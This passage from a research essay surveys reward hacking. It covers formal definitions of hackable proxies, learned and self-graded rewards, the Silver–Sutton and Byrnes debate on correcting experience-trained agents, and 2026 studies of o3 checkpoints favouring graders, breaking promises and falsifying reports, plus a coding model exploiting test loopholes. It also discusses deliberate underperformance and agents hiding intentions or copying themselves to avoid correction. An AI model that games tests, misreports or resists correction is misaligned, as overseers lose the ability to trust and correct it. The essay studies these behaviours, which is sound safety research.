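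The check also requires the agent to learn first from data without any reward hacking. Otherwise, MCVL did no better than ordinary training. In one grid world, where a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato, MCVL also needed an accurate model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort. A simpler method, which froze the reward model after the initial training and skipped the check, did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the frozen model contained errors. On the robot tasks, MCVL made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

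None of the seven tasks had a threshold based on past performance, so the experiments don't show whether MCVL would stop an agent from lowering one. The method also can't correct a mistake that the agent already values. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, where, once the reward model has learned that hitting targets is good, the check would not reject a policy that circles the lagoon.

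## What learned evaluation changes about specification and reward hacking

An agent that protects its reward function from tampering can still pursue the wrong goal, as the circling boat shows. The risk depends on how the proxy reward used in training relates to the true reward, which would express exactly what the designers want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of a proxy that can mislead.

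### When a proxy can mislead

Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes the true result worse. If no two policies meet both conditions, the pair is unhackable.

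Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the other rooms. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Any plan that scores higher on it cleans at least one more of those two rooms, so leaving the kitchen uncleaned can at most cancel the gain in true reward.

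A proxy can also leave out differences in value. Suppose it gives 1 for every room, while the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. Any two rooms are worth more than any single one, so the proxy never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen.

The safe proxies in these examples are safe only because the robot chooses from eight fixed plans. A policy in deep reinforcement learning gives each action a probability, so there are many more policies to compare. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0, and one that cleans the attic 1% of the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.01. Their true rewards are 1 and 0.01, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

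Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two reward functions treats every policy as equally good. This holds in every environment they consider, provided the agent can choose any policy, including random ones. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

The definition is strict because one bad pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never find them. A hackable proxy therefore doesn't always lead to hacking. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward ranks washing one more plate above solving climate change, but this is harmless because the robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues still conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable. They recommend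 using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking the policy before deployment.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. The definition applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the reference policy. If the reference robot flips a coin to decide whether to clean each room, it cleans 1.5 rooms on average. A robot that maximizes the attic-and-bedroom proxy cleans at least two, so that proxy is acceptable under this definition. A robot that maximizes the attic proxy may clean only one, which is fewer than the reference robot's average.

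A performance threshold also compares a policy with an earlier one, but it scores both on the training reward. If the return on this proxy reward rises while the true return falls, the new policy still counts as an improvement.

### When the reward moves with the agent

Skalse and colleagues assume that both reward functions are fixed and depend only on the current situation and action. Several kinds of learned evaluation break this assumption, but the two inequalities are still useful for checking them.

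Baselines pass the check, and so does potential-based shaping under the theorem's conditions, because neither changes the ranking of policies by reward. For the same reason, neither removes any loophole in the original reward.

SIBRE can fail even if its threshold never moves. It counts step rewards twice, which can put two policies in the wrong order and so make the pair of reward functions hackable. Ranked Reward has the same problem when it favours a risky policy over a steady one with a higher average score.

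A moving threshold adds a problem that a check of single episodes can miss. Under the improvements-only rule, failing on purpose never pays within an episode but can pay over many. To catch this, π and π′ have to stand for behaviour over the agent's whole lifetime. The agent that fails on purpose then has the higher reward and the lower true return. (This is the case that Armstrong and colleagues' term "riggable" covers.)

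With majority voting, the reward for an answer depends on the policy's other answers. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and one model outputs 7 in 60% of its responses and 12 in the rest. With many votes, 7 wins, and the model's average reward is 0.6. A model that always outputs 12 gets an average reward of 1, even though it is always wrong. The proof by Skalse and colleagues doesn't cover rewards of this kind, but the example shows that majority voting can give a less accurate model a higher reward, and why label-free training can collapse while its reward keeps rising.

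### What people specify under each method

The table lists what remains for people to specify under each mechanism, and which outside check can reveal its typical failure.

| Mechanism | People still specify | The agent can shift | Typical failure | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned values | Reward function | Return predictions | Confident errors in unfamiliar situations | Actual returns in new or adversarial tests |
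| Baselines | Reward function, comparison group | Size of updates | Noise, skewed weight between prompts | Task scores on new prompts |
| Improvement rewards | Raw score, threshold rule | The threshold | Gambling, deliberate failure | Raw scores over many episodes |
| Progress rewards | Training examples, reward formula | What the predictor sees | Circling, fooling the predictor | Separate test of success |
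| Learned reward functions | Outer measure, candidate rewards | Score on the outer measure | Exploiting a flawed measure | People reviewing behaviour |
| Votes and confidence | Questions, reward formula | Most common answer, confidence | Reinforced errors, repetition | Answer key |
| Self-grading | Rubric or grading question | Its own grades | Inflated grades, padded answers | Tests or blind human grading |

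The first two mechanisms leave the specified goal unchanged and can make a good goal easier to specify. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. Rewarding captures in chess is an example. An agent with a good value function can learn from wins and losses which captures help, so the designer can leave captures out of the reward.

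Progress rewards can reintroduce the same confusion between means and ends. Predicted success is high in situations that usually lead to success. If the agent earns reward for reaching those situations and nothing checks the outcome, reaching them becomes its goal. Ghasemipour and colleagues' robots had a mild form of this problem because part of their objective rewarded spending time in promising states.

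In the lower rows, people write less of the reward formula but make other choices that can matter just as much. The percentile in Ranked Reward determines whether the agent learns to gamble, and the wording of a rubric can change which answers win. Designers may overlook these choices because they look like technical settings.

Changing the grader along with the agent doesn't necessarily fix the grader's errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward compresses many human concerns into one number, so very different behaviours can get the same score. Strong training then pushes a model towards whichever of those behaviours is easiest to produce. If the grader adapts to the model as the model trains, the two can develop the same blind spots. A model that grades itself has this problem from the start, since the same network writes the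 answer and judges it.

### Silver and Sutton's case for consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose basing rewards more on what happens in the world and less on human judgment. They object to rewards that people assign before seeing an action's consequences. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it may reject an unusual recipe that would have tasted better, so an agent trained on such ratings can't get far beyond what experts already appreciate.

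The alternative, called a grounded reward, is a signal that comes from the environment after the agent has acted. People can be part of that environment, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results.

No single signal covers everything a user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The network then adjusts according to how satisfied the user is. This is a two-level design like those described earlier, with user feedback as the outer measure and the grounded signals as the reward that trains the agent.

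They see a safety benefit in this, because people can correct a bad reward function as its effects appear. In their example, an agent is maximizing paperclip production, and its reward is changed when people show concern, before it consumes the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people adjust the goals they set for each other, and accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

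The argument about the limits of expert judgment is strong. TD-Gammon learned from the results of its own games and matched a program trained on a large collection of expert moves. However, a reward grounded in the environment can still be a bad proxy for the intended goal. The CoastRunners score was a bad proxy even though it came from the environment and measured real consequences of the boat's actions. Similarly, a health assistant could lower a user's resting heart rate with unnecessary medication, and a tutor could raise exam results by getting the questions in advance.

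The argument for correction through feedback also has some support. Eureka used one person's comments to give a simulated humanoid a gait that most viewers preferred, but the humanoid couldn't influence the person judging it. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the system makes Bob more satisfied by changing his beliefs, and an outer measure based on satisfaction would count this as success.

### Byrnes's reply

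In *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that agents will learn mainly from experience but argues that this plan wouldn't control them. Byrnes works on alignment for agents that combine an actor, a critic and a model of the world.

The central objection is that a clever way of choosing the reward doesn't help if all the options are bad. Suppose the network that chooses the reward can combine 100 signals, such as the user's body mass index, a company's profits and the number of "likes" on a post. Byrnes argues that a powerful enough agent would do something dangerous under every possible combination, and calls the set of possible reward functions a "100-dimensional snake pit". An agent that maximizes fitness measurements, for instance, might force its user to exercise forever.

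This conclusion depends on the premise that every combination is dangerous, which Byrnes supports with examples rather than a proof. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies only that almost every combination is hackable, and a hackable reward can still produce an acceptable policy, especially if training stops early. Silver and Sutton could also reply that their agent never maximizes one fixed combination for long, because users keep changing it.

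Byrnes argues that users may lose the ability to change an agent's behaviour. Developers currently fix agents by watching for bad behaviour and editing the reward or the environment. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle. Such an agent might hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere. Feedback also arrives only after the agent acts, so it cannot correct an agent that has already disabled the feedback mechanism.

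An agent built to one of Everitt and colleagues' two designs has no incentive to avoid correction, so resistance isn't inevitable. But their result concerns idealized agents, and nobody has shown that training with grounded rewards would produce such an agent. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can still correct an agent when its mistakes become serious, and Silver and Sutton don't explain how they would ensure this.

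Another option is to reward only short-term results, which gives an agent less reason to make elaborate plans against its users. Byrnes objects that this gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He thinks a solution probably exists but doesn't claim to have one.

Byrnes was too optimistic when he suggested, in a comment under the essay, that the dishonesty of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came from a minor problem that companies would fix "in the very near future". In June 2026, the evaluation group METR tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Ordinary fixes had therefore not stopped the cheating, even without an agent that resisted them.

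### Turner on reward and goals

Byrnes's argument and Silver and Sutton's argument are both about what a reward function rewards, but a trained agent may pursue something else. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which doesn't necessarily produce an agent that cares about reward. If a robot gets a reward after eating pizza, training may leave it wanting pizza. Turner would call the robot a reward optimizer only if it reliably preferred reward without pizza to pizza without reward.

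The CoinRun experiments fit this view, because neither the actor nor the critic had adopted the rewarded coin as its goal.

Turner later added, however, that the argument covers only policy gradient methods without a model of the world, such as PPO. According to the forum question *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?*, the writer gwern objected that many other reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. KataGo's search, for example, optimizes for a predicted win, so errors in the prediction become errors in what it optimizes for. The more an agent uses a learned evaluation to choose its actions, the less Turner's original argument applies to it.

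A second difficulty is that language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, whereas Turner had reasoned that an agent would form its goals early in training, before it learned about reward. In a later essay on Turner's website, TurnTrout, Turner withdraws that argument and considers reward-optimizing models more likely than in 2022.

Turner still predicts that standard training won't produce them by itself, and says that most reported reward hacking is a different behavior. A model that writes the expected test results into its code has found an unintended solution, but it hasn't necessarily tried to control the reward. As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic nudged its model Claude in stages towards editing its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials.

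When a model bypasses tests, the code is broken in either case, but this distinction helps predict what the model will do next. A model that has learned one trick should keep using it when the grader changes, while a model that pursues the grader's approval should change its behaviour.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Telling the model about the grader in a prompt doesn't measure this reliably, because the model may suspect a test. The researchers instead trained the belief into the model:

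1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards one way of writing code, and users prefer the opposite.
2. They wrote a second set with the preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described what the grader and users wanted, but never showed a model acting on it.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how often each used the first style.

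The difference between the two rates is the grader gap:

gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when users prefer it

The grader's preference must conflict with someone else's. In early trials that stated only one preference, models inferred that others wanted the same thing, so models that followed the grader could have been trying to please the user.

The researchers applied the method to four saved versions (checkpoints) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They compared how strongly each checkpoint sided with the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law on harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The gaps between the other parties changed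 comparatively little.

A second experiment used honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
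| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. The largest effect was therefore that it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only that result might conclude that the model valued keeping its word. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, produced the same pattern.

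The method also detected differences that the researchers hadn't created. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained two models that cheated on programming tests. This training raised the average grader gap for one code style from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't measure. They tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

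The study weakens the reassuring reading of Turner's argument but doesn't refute his prediction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a late checkpoint that answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model chose reward over completing the task, which is the choice that marks a reward optimizer. However, Turner's prediction concerns models that make this choice more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also try to influence the reward signal itself. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in about 40% of cases. The study's results also can't establish whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

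### Learning the loophole before using it

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, examined what a model learns before it starts to cheat. They used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with three loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to everything. They used a complete set of tests, separate from training, to measure whether the programs really worked.

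At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether they were correct, whether the training tests would accept them, and how a bad solution might pass. Two other language models scored its replies. The scores for judging correctness crossed a set threshold at about step 27, those for predicting the tests at step 47, and those for explaining loopholes at step 103. The model began cheating frequently only at step 164.

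At step 40, the model's reasoning described 82% of a fixed set of cheating solutions as correct. By step 200, it described 14% as correct and 74% as wrong. By the end of training, about 65% of the model's own solutions passed the training tests but failed the complete ones.

The combined score helped to predict future cheating that a developer measuring only current behaviour would have missed. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time, those with low scores cheated 5% of the time 20 steps later, while those with high scores cheated 37% of the time.

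At step 180, the researchers switched some copies of the model to rewards based on the complete tests. Cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model could still explain the loopholes almost as well as before. When the researchers restored the old tests, frequent cheating resumed after 22 steps.

Knowing about loopholes isn't harmful in itself, since a good code reviewer needs the same knowledge. Beigi and colleagues suppressed the related activity patterns inside the network to try to show that this knowledge contributed to the cheating. Cheating fell by 26 percentage points, and coding accuracy on a separate test barely changed. But the model also produced more ordinary failures on the training tests, so the intervention didn't simply replace cheating with honest work. The experiments used three known loopholes in one kind of task.

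### From outside graders to self-derived rewards

Both studies concern graders outside the model, such as test suites. Neither trained a model on its own votes, confidence or grades, so applying their findings to those rewards is an extrapolation.

A model that grades itself might learn to exploit its grader more easily than a coding model learns to exploit hidden tests, because the self-grading model is itself the grader, while the coding model can only infer what the tests check from its rewards. The self-praise in Zhong's experiment and the overconfident proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* are consistent with this, but neither shows that the model understood its grader. Training could have reinforced confident wording simply because it earned higher grades.

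When rewards come from votes or confidence, it may not matter whether the model understands the grader. A model can become more consistent in a wrong answer without knowing how the reward works, as the small simulated models in Ding's experiments did. Such a collapse might therefore happen without the warning signs that Beigi and colleagues found.

The result from switching tests may apply more directly. If a model has learned to exploit its own grades, an outside check might stop the behaviour without removing the ability, and the behaviour could return when the check ends. The method of Højmark and colleagues could also test whether agents try to influence a performance threshold. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that poor results lower its future threshold, and another to believe that the threshold never falls. If only the first copy started to fail on purpose, its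 belief about the threshold would be the likely cause.
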